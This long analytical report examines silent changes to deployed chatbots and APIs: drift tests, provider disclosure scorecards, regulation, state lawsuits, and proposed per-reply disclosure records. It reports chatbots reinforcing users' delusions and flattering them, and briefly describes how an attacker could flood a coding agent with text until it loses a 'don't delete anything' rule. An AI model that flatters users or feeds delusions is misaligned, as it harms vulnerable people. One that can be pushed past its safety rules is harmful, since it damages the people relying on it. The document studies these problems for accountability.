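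Kirgis and colleagues could not identify why GPT-4o differed between the app and the API. One possible cause is that the app adds a system prompt, tools and safety filters that a plain API request lacks. Another is the safety router that OpenAI began testing in September 2025, since there was no sign that it operated in the API.

The gap between the API and ChatGPT also depended on the length of the conversation. In the API, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated from the start, while in ChatGPT it reached similar levels after about 15 turns. In the app, GPT-4o's suggestions to seek help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, whereas GPT-5's increased until near the end. A test that stopped after one reply would not have shown these changes.

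### ChatGPT-5 tested twice

The researchers also compared their API results from early October 2025 with those that Sam Paech, the test's developer, had obtained in mid-August, shortly after GPT-5 launched. They used only the 14 openings common to both and had GPT-5 grade the replies. In August, the model behind the alias gpt-5-chat-latest scored about ten times as high for harmful behavior as for helpful behavior. By October the balance had reversed, with a gap of about the same order.

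GPT-4o's scores were roughly the same on both dates, so the reversal is unlikely to come from a difference in how the two teams ran the test. Such a difference should have changed GPT-4o's scores too. The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. On the October conversations, the student graders gave GPT-5 a helpful score only about 2.6 times its harmful score.

Kirgis and colleagues present the result as evidence of how quickly and opaquely models change. But the model behind an alias is supposed to change, and the October test may well have measured the update for users in distress that OpenAI announced on 3 October. If so, OpenAI had disclosed the change, and the test added an independent estimate of its effect.

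A test of an alias remains informative about the day it was run, and a test of a dated snapshot should remain valid for longer, so the conclusion that such changes make safety testing "practically for naught" goes too far. But because of these changes, a published safety score for an alias needs to include the test date.

### How small a change a test can resolve

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Jerry Kaplan, Stanford University, October 2026) proposes that studies routinely state the smallest change they could have detected, as a laboratory states the precision of its scales.

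Kaplan first ran a null test, comparing two sets of answers from the same model, so the true difference was zero. The test for self-interested answers wrongly showed a difference in two of 40 versions of two small open models, as expected at a 5% error rate. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, his tests for self-interest and for accepting human oversight could reliably detect changes as small as about 3 to 11 percentage points. A test with 35 harmful requests could detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points.

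In Kaplan's data, the best way to make a comparison more precise was to ask more different questions. Adding new wordings of the same question helps less than it seems to, because a model tends to treat them alike. This similarity multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. A better grader would also help little, since only 2–16% of the noise came from grading and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness.

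*LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that GPT-5 behaved similarly in its two interfaces, but 14 conversations were too few to rule out a large difference in harmful behavior. By Kaplan's rule of 2.8 standard errors, the smallest difference the study could reliably have detected was about 2.2 points, roughly as large as the scores themselves.

Kaplan also found that a test can miss a change completely if it runs the model only with reasoning on. He fine-tuned a model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's rate of acceptable answers about self-interest was only 1.2 points lower than after training on good advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, it was 30 points lower. If a provider deployed new weights like these and later cut the default thinking time, users might only then notice a decline that the new weights had caused. Kaplan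 induced the change deliberately in a small model, so it is unknown whether commercial updates have ever had this effect.

### What the tests miss, and what they catch by mistake

Few of these tools work in consumer apps, which do not return log probabilities or let users set the temperature. The multiple-choice test could in principle be run in an app, but each check takes 250 messages, which would soon use up many subscribers' allowances. Kirgis and colleagues needed students to copy 560 replies by hand to test two models once.

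A tester with one account sees only the version that account receives. If an experiment reaches 5% of users, a single account has a 95% chance of missing it, and a tester would need 59 accounts for a 95% chance of having at least one in the experiment. Temporary chats make tests more repeatable because they exclude memory, but for the same reason they can't show how a new memory system affects someone with two years of history.

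Fixed prompts also miss changes that depend on a trigger. The prompt "x" would never have activated the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, which acted only on requests about frontier AI development. The bug that erased Claude Code's reasoning in spring 2026 appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge in the log-probability study that tests that read only the first token can miss a change in reply length.

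Sensitive tests react to changes that hardly matter to users. When *Stability Monitor* flagged a Parasail endpoint in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. One of the 37 changes in the log-probability study was probably just a change in how the software displayed tokens, since the probabilities had stayed the same. Kaplan's readings for an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, as much as the smallest change his test could detect. Miao and colleagues found that changing a system prompt or sampling settings could make an endpoint fail their test even when the model was the same.

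An alarm therefore shows that the outputs have changed, but not why, or whether they have got worse. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using the cheap test to detect changes and running larger evaluations when it finds one. These can show whether the model now writes worse code or refuses more often. To tell whether the cause is new weights, a new system prompt or different chips, a tester usually needs information from the provider, as in the Together AI and Parasail cases.

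## 2026: what must be disclosed after release, and how much is

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how much providers publish about changes to their models. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API and seven hosts, which run other companies' models for developers. They counted only what anyone could find in public documents, terms of service and ordinary API responses.

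### Nine providers and 29 questions

The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, safety evaluations and the retirement of old models. A provider can earn up to 37 points. One person assigned the scores based on more than 270 pieces of evidence, including archived web pages, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported them.

| Provider | Points | Share of the points available to it |
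|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62% |
| Cohere | 22 | 63% |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54% |
| Google | 18 | 49% |
| xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek | 15 each | 41% |
| AI21 | 12 | 34% |
| Meta | 8 | 22% |

Cohere has fewer points than OpenAI but a slightly higher percentage, because two questions about consumer chatbots did not apply to it.

All nine providers use dated or numbered model names in their APIs, and eight keep a changelog. The changelogs mostly record launches and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in how existing models behave, and only two point out changes that affect safety. Seven of the providers also run a chatbot, and none discloses which dated version the chatbot uses.

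The total score is a poor measure of silent changes. Six of the questions are about retiring models, so a provider can score points on them without logging a new filter. Only Mistral got credit for reporting changes to its chatbot, because the researchers looked for them in changelogs written for developers. OpenAI's separate release notes for ChatGPT apparently did not count, although ChatGPT users would look there.

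The hosts also differ in ways their scores don't show. Six of the seven got three points out of four, but only Together AI discloses how precisely it stores each model's weights. For example, it discloses that it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq does not say which format it uses for the same model.

### Matching a safety report to the model in use

A hospital whose software uses GPT-5 through the API can't tell from OpenAI's system card whether the published safety tests apply to its version. The card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without identifying the snapshot that produced them, while the API offers a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07.

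Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that let an outsider trace an API response back to a safety evaluation of the same model. Anthropic came closest, identifying a fixed version in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 and stating that it evaluated the final release. But some of the dangerous-capability scores in the card are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

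Seven of the nine providers publish numerical safety results, so a lack of testing does not explain the missing link. A stronger link is possible. Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each version by a hash, a code calculated from the version's files that changes if the files do. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names, and a hash of a model's files would not reveal a new router or filter outside them.

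Independent tests could help, but the researchers count six of the nine providers as restricting them. That count may overstate the restrictions, because only Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking. The other five prohibit certain competing uses, which might or might not cover a safety test. Testers still risk losing access. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a competing-use clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

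### Three proposed triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose that three kinds of event should create a duty to act:

| Trigger | Example | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model gains a dangerous ability, or refuses far fewer requests on a fixed safety test | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than an agreed amount | Update the documentation |
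| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, filter, router, tool or limit on thinking | Log the change within a fixed period |

They also want legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for research or auditing.

The component trigger would cover OpenAI's cut to ChatGPT's thinking time in January 2026 without anyone having to prove that answers got worse. Read literally, it would also require an entry for every experiment with a system prompt, and the proposal has no separate rule for experiments. The researchers acknowledge that the drift trigger could miss changes if a provider kept answers stable on the test prompts while behavior changed elsewhere, so they suggest changing the prompts regularly or keeping some secret.

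The study measures disclosure, and most of its evidence that models change comes from providers' own documents. For instance, DeepSeek's API name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. That shows how often the model behind an alias can change, but not whether a dated snapshot stays the same.

### The same audit five weeks and a year later

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested the same dated snapshot of a model twice, a year apart. The model acted as an investor, reading a startup pitch and deciding whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same, and the founders differed only in their names, pronouns and universities. Each run covered 216 founder profiles, with 25 replies per profile.

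The GPT-4.1 snapshot received identical prompts in September 2025 and a year later. In the first test, it gave founders from elite universities such as Harvard about €17,000 more on average than founders from less prestigious ones. In the second, the gap was about €13,000, a fall from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. The snapshot also no longer favored founders with French names over white American ones.

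When Facchini tested nine such effects together, the pattern had changed more than chance would readily explain. But none of the nine changes was significant on its own in the strictest test, which treated the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of replies, as the sample. With so few names, joint tests can also produce too many false positives. The 2025 responses had no record of which model produced them, so the link to GPT-4.1 depends on the saved program that made the requests.

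This suggests that a dated snapshot behaved differently, though not necessarily because its weights changed. OpenAI warns in its documentation that it reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year, which can change the same model's output.

Facchini repeated the test on six models five weeks later. The table gives the advantage for elite universities in standard deviations:

| Model | September 2026 | October 2026 | Evidence of a change |
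|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.38 | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.77 | 0.84 | None after correction for multiple tests |
| Mistral Large | 0.51 | 0.57 | None after correction for multiple tests |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 | 0.17 | Weak; the result also moved a lot within one run |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.71 | 0.88 | Strong, but the cause is unknown |
| Gemini Flash | 0.41 (version 3.7) | 0.61 (version 3.8) | A different model |

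Claude's increase might still be ordinary variation between runs, since one repetition is too few to measure that variation. Anthropic promises to keep the same weights under a fixed model name, but not the same infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

The Gemini change is better documented. On 8 October 2026, Google announced in a changelog that requests for gemini-3.7-flash were now redirected to gemini-3.8-flash. According to Facchini, Google disclosed the switch in its documentation but not in the model's responses. The October run requested version 3.8 by name, however, so its logs contain no redirected responses to check this against. A developer who kept using the old name and missed the changelog could have been relying on an audit of a different model.

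The replacement model can also have the same bias in another form. When funding founders, DeepSeek's 2025 model gave those from elite universities about €30,000 more than other founders, while its successor gave them only about €9,000 more. But the gap in how often the two groups got funding rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have thought the bias had shrunk.

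### Notice periods and the right to change a service

Facchini also compared what providers promise before they retire a model with what they did, using documents read in October 2026:

| Company | Notice promised for standard models | Notice given in the case examined |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months, for the GPT-4.1 snapshot |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months, for a 2024 version of Mistral Large |
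| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement examined |
| Google | None stated | About 3½ months, for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI | 2–3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Only a removal date found, for DeepSeek V3.1 |

In the two cases where promised and actual notice could be compared, the actual notice was about half as long. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason for the short notice on the GPT-4.1 snapshot.

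These promises are in documentation that the companies can edit. Anthropic's 60-day promise, for example, does not appear in its commercial terms. Google reserves the right to discontinue an API at any time without liability. OpenAI lets customers end their contracts if it materially reduces what a service can do, but this helps only customers who notice the reduction. None of the public contracts guarantees a stable model or advance notice of changes to a model, though large customers may negotiate better terms.

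Even when a provider keeps its promise to give notice before retiring a model, that promise covers only the end of the model's life. Changing the filter behind a model name that stays in service doesn't start the notice period.

### What counts as a modified model

Some laws are written as if an audited system will stay much the same. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to commission independent bias audits, each valid for up to a year. The notice periods above are all shorter than that.

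The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to regulators on request. It also entitles businesses that build on these models to a separate set of information, but gives no such right to people who chat with them.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a provider's further training after the first large training run as part of the same model's life, so a model with updated weights does not usually count as a new model. Another company that modifies the model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Abraham and Bucknall point out that a compute threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and offers little guidance on prompts, filters or routers.

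The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, goes further for the most powerful models. Signatories must update their risk report if a change seriously undermines their case that the model's risks are acceptable. More training, new tools or extra computing power for each answer could have that effect. The updated report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

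The Act has a stricter test for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, where a substantial modification is an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The company selling the system must monitor it throughout its life, but Facchini found no rule requiring the underlying model's supplier to tell that company about changes.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, so large developers largely set the threshold themselves, though they must explain in their safety frameworks how they do so. New York's RAISE Act, amended in 2026 and taking effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the California law.

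None of these laws deals with all the changes a chatbot provider can make, so the following entries are interpretations:

| Change | EU rules for general-purpose models | California's law, and New York's from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight refresh | Usually the same model; the provider updates its documentation, and its risk report if the risks change enough | A new report only if the developer considers the change substantial |
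| New filter or threshold | Same model; a signatory updates its risk report if the change seriously weakens its safety case | Probably no new report, since a separate filter is not part of the model |
| New default, such as less thinking | Same model; more thinking is likelier than less to require an updated risk report | Probably no new report |
| Experiment | No separate rule; the duty depends on what the experiment changes | No separate rule; a trial of substantially modified weights could count |

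When Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, it added a safety filter but kept the same weights. Users could get different answers to some questions, but it would be hard to call the model itself substantially modified.

These rules mainly target severe risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks, so they are badly suited to disclosing the changes that chatbot users complain about most. Reducing a model's reasoning may worsen its medical answers while making it less dangerous as these laws define danger. Even if updating a model's weights required a California report, the report would cover things like the release date, intended uses and, for large developers, assessments of catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have published such a report for its April 2025 update without mentioning flattery.

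### The Arizona lawsuit

Consumer-protection law applies to existing models as well as new ones. Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act, for example, prohibits sellers from concealing an important fact if they intend buyers to rely on the omission.

Arizona relies on this law in its suit of 14 October 2026, which accuses OpenAI of concealing features that made ChatGPT flatter its users. KJZZ's *Mayes sues OpenAI, says chatbot exposes Arizona kids to serious harms* (2026) reports that the concealed features allegedly simulate human compassion. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to disclose serious harms, such as encouraging delusional thoughts, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*.

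Seven other states announced similar suits that day. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated, shared lawyers and used long identical passages, so the eight suits should not count as independent findings. No court has established the allegations, as *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) notes. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* (Arab News) notes that all the alleged incidents may predate the version for teenagers OpenAI introduced in August.

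Arizona's reported claims concern how OpenAI designed and marketed ChatGPT, not whether it logged each update. But if Arizona wins, a court in a later case might treat a hidden change as a concealed fact. Intent would matter, so a secret decision to make a chatbot more flattering would be easier to challenge than OpenAI's accidental cut to the Extended thinking setting.

Such suits are also slow and usually follow harm. In a suit filed on 23 October, however, Texas asks a court to require independent safety review and approval before OpenAI releases any model to Texans, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*. That requirement would cover a new model, but whether it covered a revised prompt or filter would depend on what the court counted as a release.

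### Changes that nobody has to report

Providers have no specific duty to tell users about several kinds of change, and they don't regularly do so. These changes include small experiments, adjustments to a classifier's threshold, continued training of a router, new sampling settings in an app, and edits to the hidden instructions that control what a chatbot stores in memory or keeps when it summarizes a long conversation. If a change raised a severe risk, the provider might have to include it in a report to the EU's AI Office, but users would not necessarily see that report.

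Users are more likely to learn about weight refreshes and new defaults, because providers often announce them voluntarily. But the announcements can be late or vague, and a provider can make its voluntary standards less specific. In October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Tom's Guide reported that the company had removed most of the detailed rules on style and now wanted the tone to suit each person. This may improve conversations, but it gives users fewer published rules for checking a change in tone.

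## Which changes could be disclosed, kind by kind

A provider could not report every change to its chatbot, even if it wanted to. It can't report a bug it hasn't found, and it shouldn't publish what one customer told the chatbot about her health. But in a few minutes, a provider could log many of the changes that no law requires it to report.

Five questions help to separate the easy cases from the hard ones:

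- Does the provider know that the change happened? An engineer who edits a prompt knows. In late August 2025 nobody at Anthropic knew that a fault was dropping Claude's most likely tokens.
- Can the provider describe the effect? It may know exactly what it changed and have only a rough idea of how the replies will differ.
- What does reporting cost? The cost includes readers' attention, because important entries are easy to miss in a very long log.
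- Would publication help someone misuse the chatbot, or expose personal data?
- Can an outsider check the claim? If not, users have to take the provider's word for it.

The ratings below and the proposals that follow them are editorial judgments. They assume a provider with the resources of OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Kind of change | Does the provider know? | Can it describe the effect? | Cost of reporting | Risk of publishing | Can an outsider check? |
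|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight refresh | Yes | Partly, after evaluations | Low for the date, moderate for results | Low | Often in the API, hardly in the app |
| Memory | Yes for the system; each profile changes automatically | Only on average | Low for the instructions, moderate for a personal page | High for the contents, unless only the user sees them | Each user, for her own account |
| Tool definitions | Yes | Partly | Very low | Low, apart from a few security details | Partly, by extracting the prompt |
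| Inserted instructions | Yes | Partly | Very low | Low for the wording, higher for the exact trigger | Partly, by extraction |
| Sampling and serving | Yes for settings, no for bugs | Usually for settings | Low for settings, high for every server change | Low | Often in the API |
| Reasoning effort | Yes, except for mistakes | Yes | Very low | Low | In the API, by counting tokens |
| Routing | Yes for rules; only by measuring for a router in training | Yes, as shares of messages | Low | Low for the model used, higher for the exact rules | Rarely |
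| Safety filters | Yes | Yes, as error rates on fixed tests | Moderate | High for thresholds, low for overall rates | Roughly, with many test messages |
| Shortened conversations | Yes | Partly | Very low | Low | Partly, by asking about early messages |
| Experiments | Yes | Often only at the end | Low if software does it | Low, but users' knowledge can spoil the result | Rarely, by comparing accounts |

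Changes to reasoning effort are the easiest to disclose. Changes to safety filters are the hardest, because the details that would explain a refusal to an honest user are often the ones an attacker wants.

### Seven forms of disclosure

A dated public entry is the simplest form of disclosure. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a weight refresh on 6 August and described its aim of making the model more reliable with facts and its answers more focused. OpenAI also tags some entries in its API changelog with the model and the part of the API they concern, so developers can skip those that don't affect them. Software could filter the entries for developers if the changelog came as a machine-readable feed, but Abraham and Bucknall found such a feed at only two of nine providers.

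Before-and-after evaluation results show how large a change was. OpenAI published them for GPT-6 Luna in October 2026, including the scores that fell. To publish such results, a provider needs a way to tell versions apart when the model name stays the same. An easy way is to label them by month, as OpenAI did in August for two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A label on a reply can show what happened to that one message, which a changelog can't do because two people may get different treatment on the same day. Anthropic's API has a detailed label for fallbacks.

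A personal page can show a user what the chatbot has stored about her and which experiments she is in. ChatGPT already has part of this for memory. On 5 May 2026 OpenAI introduced memory sources on all of ChatGPT's consumer plans, letting users see and correct some of the information behind a personalized reply, according to Devicebase's *Memory sources and more personalized responses in ChatGPT* (2026). For experiments, there is a precedent in the Firefox browser, whose about:studies page has long listed the studies a user's copy is taking part in.

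Aggregate filter rates show how often a safeguard acts across all users. Anthropic published estimates of this kind for Claude Fable 5.

Delayed publication means reporting a change or its details after a set time. OpenAI did this in October 2025, when it waited about three weeks to publish the detailed results of its update for users in distress. Security researchers routinely hold back the details of a software flaw until people have had time to install a fix.

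Finally, a provider can report confidentially to an auditor or regulator. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must already send the AI Office reports of which the public sees at most a summary.

### OpenAI's system_fingerprint field

OpenAI once attached a code to API replies that could help developers detect changes to its systems. *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*, which OpenAI published on 6 November 2023, introduced the code together with an optional seed, a number that makes the software repeat the same random choices when it picks tokens. The code, called system_fingerprint, identified the configuration of OpenAI's servers. If two requests with the same seed got different answers and different codes, a change on OpenAI's side might be responsible.

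At first this worked with only two models, and the code was hard to use for detecting changes. One developer tried to use it to log model changes and described the result in *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a post on OpenAI's forum. Four requests to gpt-3.5-turbo returned one code three times and another once. A dated version of the model returned the same two codes in the same proportions. OpenAI was probably running several server configurations at once, so a new code could mean that OpenAI had changed something or just that the request had reached a different machine.

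In November 2026 OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* marked both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, meaning developers should stop relying on them. The page gives no reason, and its sample response no longer includes the fingerprint. xAI had copied the fingerprint. Apidog's *Fingerprint*, a copy of xAI's documentation from September 2025, describes a field with the same name that identifies the current state of xAI's backend.

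The field did not describe what had changed, because it combined the whole configuration into one code and developers could not look up what a new code stood for. Separate codes for the weights, the prompt and the serving software would have been more useful, especially with a public list of the dates when each code first appeared.

For each reply, OpenAI's API still reports how many tokens the model used for reasoning, whether a content filter removed anything, and which processing tier handled the request, which may not be the tier the developer asked for. Developers can also request the results of OpenAI's moderation check.

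### Weights, effort and servers

A provider knows when it replaces a model's weights, so it can always log the date, but describing the result is harder. In August 2024 Ted Sanders of OpenAI wrote that training a model "can be more discovery than invention". He added that OpenAI had long wanted to publish notes on how each model differed, but did not want to give "false confidence with a shallow story" (comment preserved in Willison, 2024).

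His worry is reasonable, since someone who reads that an update improved science answers may not think to watch for flattery. That is a reason to keep the description modest, but not to leave out the date. An entry could read "New weights today. We are still measuring the effects", and the provider could add results as they came in.

Such entries would also be few enough to read. Among the API hosts that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, Fireworks had the highest rate of detected changes, about 2.2 a year per model. At that rate, a log covering all 14 Fireworks models in the study would need about 31 entries a year. The study may have missed small changes, but a developer who uses one model would still have few entries to read.

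A provider's claim about which version is running is hard to check. As Abraham and Bucknall point out, the model name in an API response is only the provider's assertion. A provider with private weights could publish a hash of each new version, the kind of code that Replicate calculates from a model's files. Nobody could reconstruct the weights from the hash, but an auditor with access to the company's servers could recalculate it to confirm which version was running. A company that uses several types of chip, as Anthropic does, might need a separate hash for each.

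A dated table of aliases would be a much easier improvement. Only two of the nine providers publish a single list that shows which snapshot each alias currently points to.

For reasoning effort, a provider could publish the average number of reasoning tokens that each setting produces on a fixed set of questions. If Standard averaged 4,000 tokens in December and 2,500 in January, users would learn more from those figures than from a note that OpenAI had adjusted the default. Developers could run the same questions through the API and compare the token counts. ChatGPT users could only time the replies, and reply times also depend on how busy the servers are.

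Regular measurement would also help catch mistakes. A daily chart of the average for Extended would probably have revealed the accidental cut of January 2026 within days.

A new temperature or top-p threshold in a chat app also takes one line to report. But a company may move requests between servers many times a day, and almost none of this affects the answers, so a sensible log would include lasting choices and leave out routine moves. Together AI's labels, for example, show whether it runs a model in MXFP4, FP8, INT8 or BF16, formats that use 4, 8, 8 and 16 bits per number. Abraham and Bucknall conclude from this one exception that other hosts could do the same if they chose to.

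This rule would have missed the load-balancing change that misrouted many Claude requests in August 2025, because that change was routine. Routine changes belong in a full internal log that engineers and auditors can search later.

No log can include a bug that the provider has not found. But the provider can promise that, within a fixed time of confirming a bug, it will publish the dates, the models and the share of requests affected. Anthropic's two postmortems contained most of this information. Until a bug is found, a complete log of deliberate changes would make users' complaints more useful. If Claude Code seemed worse in the last week of March and the log listed no new prompt, weights or effort setting that week, a fault would be a more likely explanation.

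### Prompt text, reminders and memory

Providers could publish tool definitions and inserted instructions with almost no effort, because the text already exists. OpenAI publishes this kind of text for Codex. Claude's full prompts can exceed 20,000 words, but a returning reader needs only the lines that changed, and software can mark those automatically. A provider might black out a few passages, such as the address of an internal system. Keeping the rest secret offers little protection from determined attackers, because people regularly extract these prompts from the models.

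Even the complete text of a prompt would not show users the effect of an edit. Anthropic's own tests at first did not detect the effect of the length limits it added to Claude Code's prompt. But users who have the text and the date of an edit can run a comparison themselves.

The exact trigger for an inserted reminder is more sensitive than the wording. An attacker who knew which phrases set off a cybersecurity reminder could avoid them. A general description such as "added when a conversation becomes long" would help an attacker very little.

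Publishing the wording still would not show Mary Vale whether Claude had received a reminder at 3 a.m. The app would need to mark the reply to show that. The mark should be tactful, because someone in a fragile state may be upset to read that the chatbot has been looking for signs of psychosis. "Anthropic added its standard reminder for long conversations" is accurate and much gentler, and it could link to the full text.

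For memory, a company can publish the instructions that determine what the software stores, but it should show the stored information only to the user, on a private page. OpenAI cautions that ChatGPT's memory can change as a user's context changes, so a user couldn't tell from today's profile alone why the answers are different from last month's. She might be able to tell from a dated history. That history would also let anyone who borrowed her phone read things she had since deleted, so she should be able to erase it or turn it off.

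An incomplete page can cause its own problems. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.5 Instant shows you what it remembered* warned businesses that the partial record in ChatGPT's memory sources could conflict with their own system logs.

### Routing and safety filters

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how the company labels a change of model in its API. If a classifier stops Claude Fable 5 from answering and the developer has enabled fallback, the response names the model that answered. A marker in the response also identifies the model that declined, the model that took over and the category of the refusal, such as "cyber" or "bio". A list of attempts records how many tokens each model processed.

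Developers can still misread this label. After a fallback, Anthropic's software stores the choice for about an hour and may send later messages in the conversation straight to the second model. Those replies have no fallback marker because no classifier declined the request. The developer's program can detect the switch only by checking the name of the answering model or the list of attempts. The category can also be blank. Anthropic's online model list does not include each model's default routes, so developers who use the defaults learn where a request went only from the response.

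A chat app could show the same facts in one line under the reply. ChatGPT showed some of them in 2025 with a "Used GPT-5" note, though users had trouble finding it.

A router that keeps learning changes without any single edit to log, so the provider would have to report the share of messages sent to each model. It could report each month, for example, that 22% of messages went to the reasoning model, down from 30% the month before (invented figures). That would not explain any particular reply, but a free user who had been getting weaker answers to hard questions would learn of a likely cause.

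Disclosing changes to safety filters requires the most caution. If a provider published a classifier's threshold and its score for each message, an attacker could adjust a request until it passed. Overall rates are much safer to publish. With the two thresholds in the earlier example, a provider could report that false alarms on a fixed set of harmless messages had risen from 0.1% to 1%. This would explain to honest users why the chatbot had begun to refuse ordinary requests, and an attacker would learn only that the filter was stricter.

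Reporting that a filter has become looser is riskier, because it encourages people to retry requests that failed before. A monthly figure or an entry delayed by a few weeks is better than an entry on the day of the change. An auditor could see the exact threshold and all the test messages, and confirm that the published rates were correct.

Anthropic evidently measures false positives by category, since it uses the results to decide which blocked requests to charge for. However, its documentation does not give the false positive rates.

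The same model can also have different filters on different services. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure turns on a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have. A developer who moved from OpenAI's API to Azure could get new refusals even though the model's weights were the same. None of the nine providers links its content policy to particular model versions, so an entry about a filter should name the models and services the filter covers.

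### Shortened conversations and experiments

Software that shortens a conversation has to count the tokens anyway, so it can easily report how many it removed. Anthropic's API already does this when it clears old material. The sample response in Anthropic's *Context editing* shows eight tool results cleared, totaling 50,000 tokens. Developers can also preview how long a prompt will be after the cut before they send it.

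According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can request a summary of a conversation, let the API write one when the conversation reaches a length they have set, or use their own software. In each case the developer at least decides when the conversation is summarized, while people using a chat app usually don't.

An app could draw a line across the conversation and note that the model no longer receives the messages above it. If the app had replaced them with a summary, the user could open the summary and add what was missing. She could not tell from a token count alone whether the software had removed her mention of an allergy or just small talk.

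The objection about volume is strongest for experiments, since a large company may run thousands a year. But a user needs to see only the experiments she is part of, and only those that change the model, its instructions, its level of effort or what her plan includes, not those that change something like a button's color.

Researchers may still object that the list would spoil the results. A provider can limit this by showing both groups the same neutral description. If everyone in a group saw the same code, users could compare codes on a forum and work out who had the new version. Giving each account a random code would prevent this, and users could still quote their codes when reporting problems. The provider could replace the neutral description with a full one after the test.

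Disclosure would not make every experiment acceptable. If a test could affect the wellbeing of vulnerable users, listing it on a page they may never open is a poor substitute for getting their consent.

### A record for one reply

Suppose the subscriber who asked whether two medicines are safe together could open a small "Details" panel under the answer. The values below are invented:

| Field | Value | What she learns | What a researcher learns | What an attacker learns |
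|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Version of 12 September | Whether the model has changed since her last question | Which replies to group together, and which safety report applies | When to retry old attacks on a new version |
| Effort | Medium; 1,850 reasoning tokens | Whether a hasty answer might come from less thinking | Whether two tests used comparable settings | Very little |
| Fallback | None | That the model she selected answered | Which replies to count separately | That this wording passed the classifier |
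| Tokens dropped | 18,000 | That the model may no longer have her message about kidney trouble | Whether a failure might come from missing text | How much text it takes to push an earlier instruction out |
| Experiment | Code K7-204 | That a test may explain why a friend gets different answers | That this account may not represent the public version | Little from one account; perhaps more from many |

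Suppose she asked the same question in October and November, and only the October answer warned her about her kidneys. The records for both answers show the same weights and effort and no fallback, but the November record also shows that the software dropped part of her conversation because it had become too long. She can repeat the fact about her kidneys and ask again. She could not have learned about the dropped text from the changelog, because the provider had not changed anything.

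The fallback field may matter most to researchers. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), already uses Anthropic's version of it. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the tool records which model produced each reply, so a tester can separate Fable 5's answers from those of the model that replaced it. The feature works only with Anthropic's own API. On the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, Inspect ignores the setting and displays a warning.

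Some of these disclosures could help attackers. The fallback field would show someone rewording a forbidden request when he has succeeded, though Anthropic accepts this risk even for biology and cybersecurity. The count of dropped tokens is a smaller risk. Someone who wanted a coding agent to lose the rule "don't delete anything" could give it long documents and watch the count rise. Storing the user's standing instructions separately, as Wang and colleagues did, protects against this better than hiding the count.

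Most of these fields already exist somewhere. Anthropic's API reports fallbacks and cleared tokens, and OpenAI's API reports reasoning tokens. The clearest gap is that chat apps don't identify which weights are in use. Adding fields for the system prompt version and any inserted reminder would cover much of what remains.

The record would have to come from the software that ran the model. If the panel only repeated the user's menu choice, it would be wrong whenever a different model ran, which is when the user would need it. At least one ChatGPT user has reported a label that seemed to name the wrong model. Outsiders could test part of the record by sending the same questions repeatedly and checking whether the answers shifted while the weights field stayed the same.

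The panel should also stay private by default. A record of a fallback in a category such as self-harm would reveal something about the person who wrote the message, so the app should leave it out when she shares the conversation.
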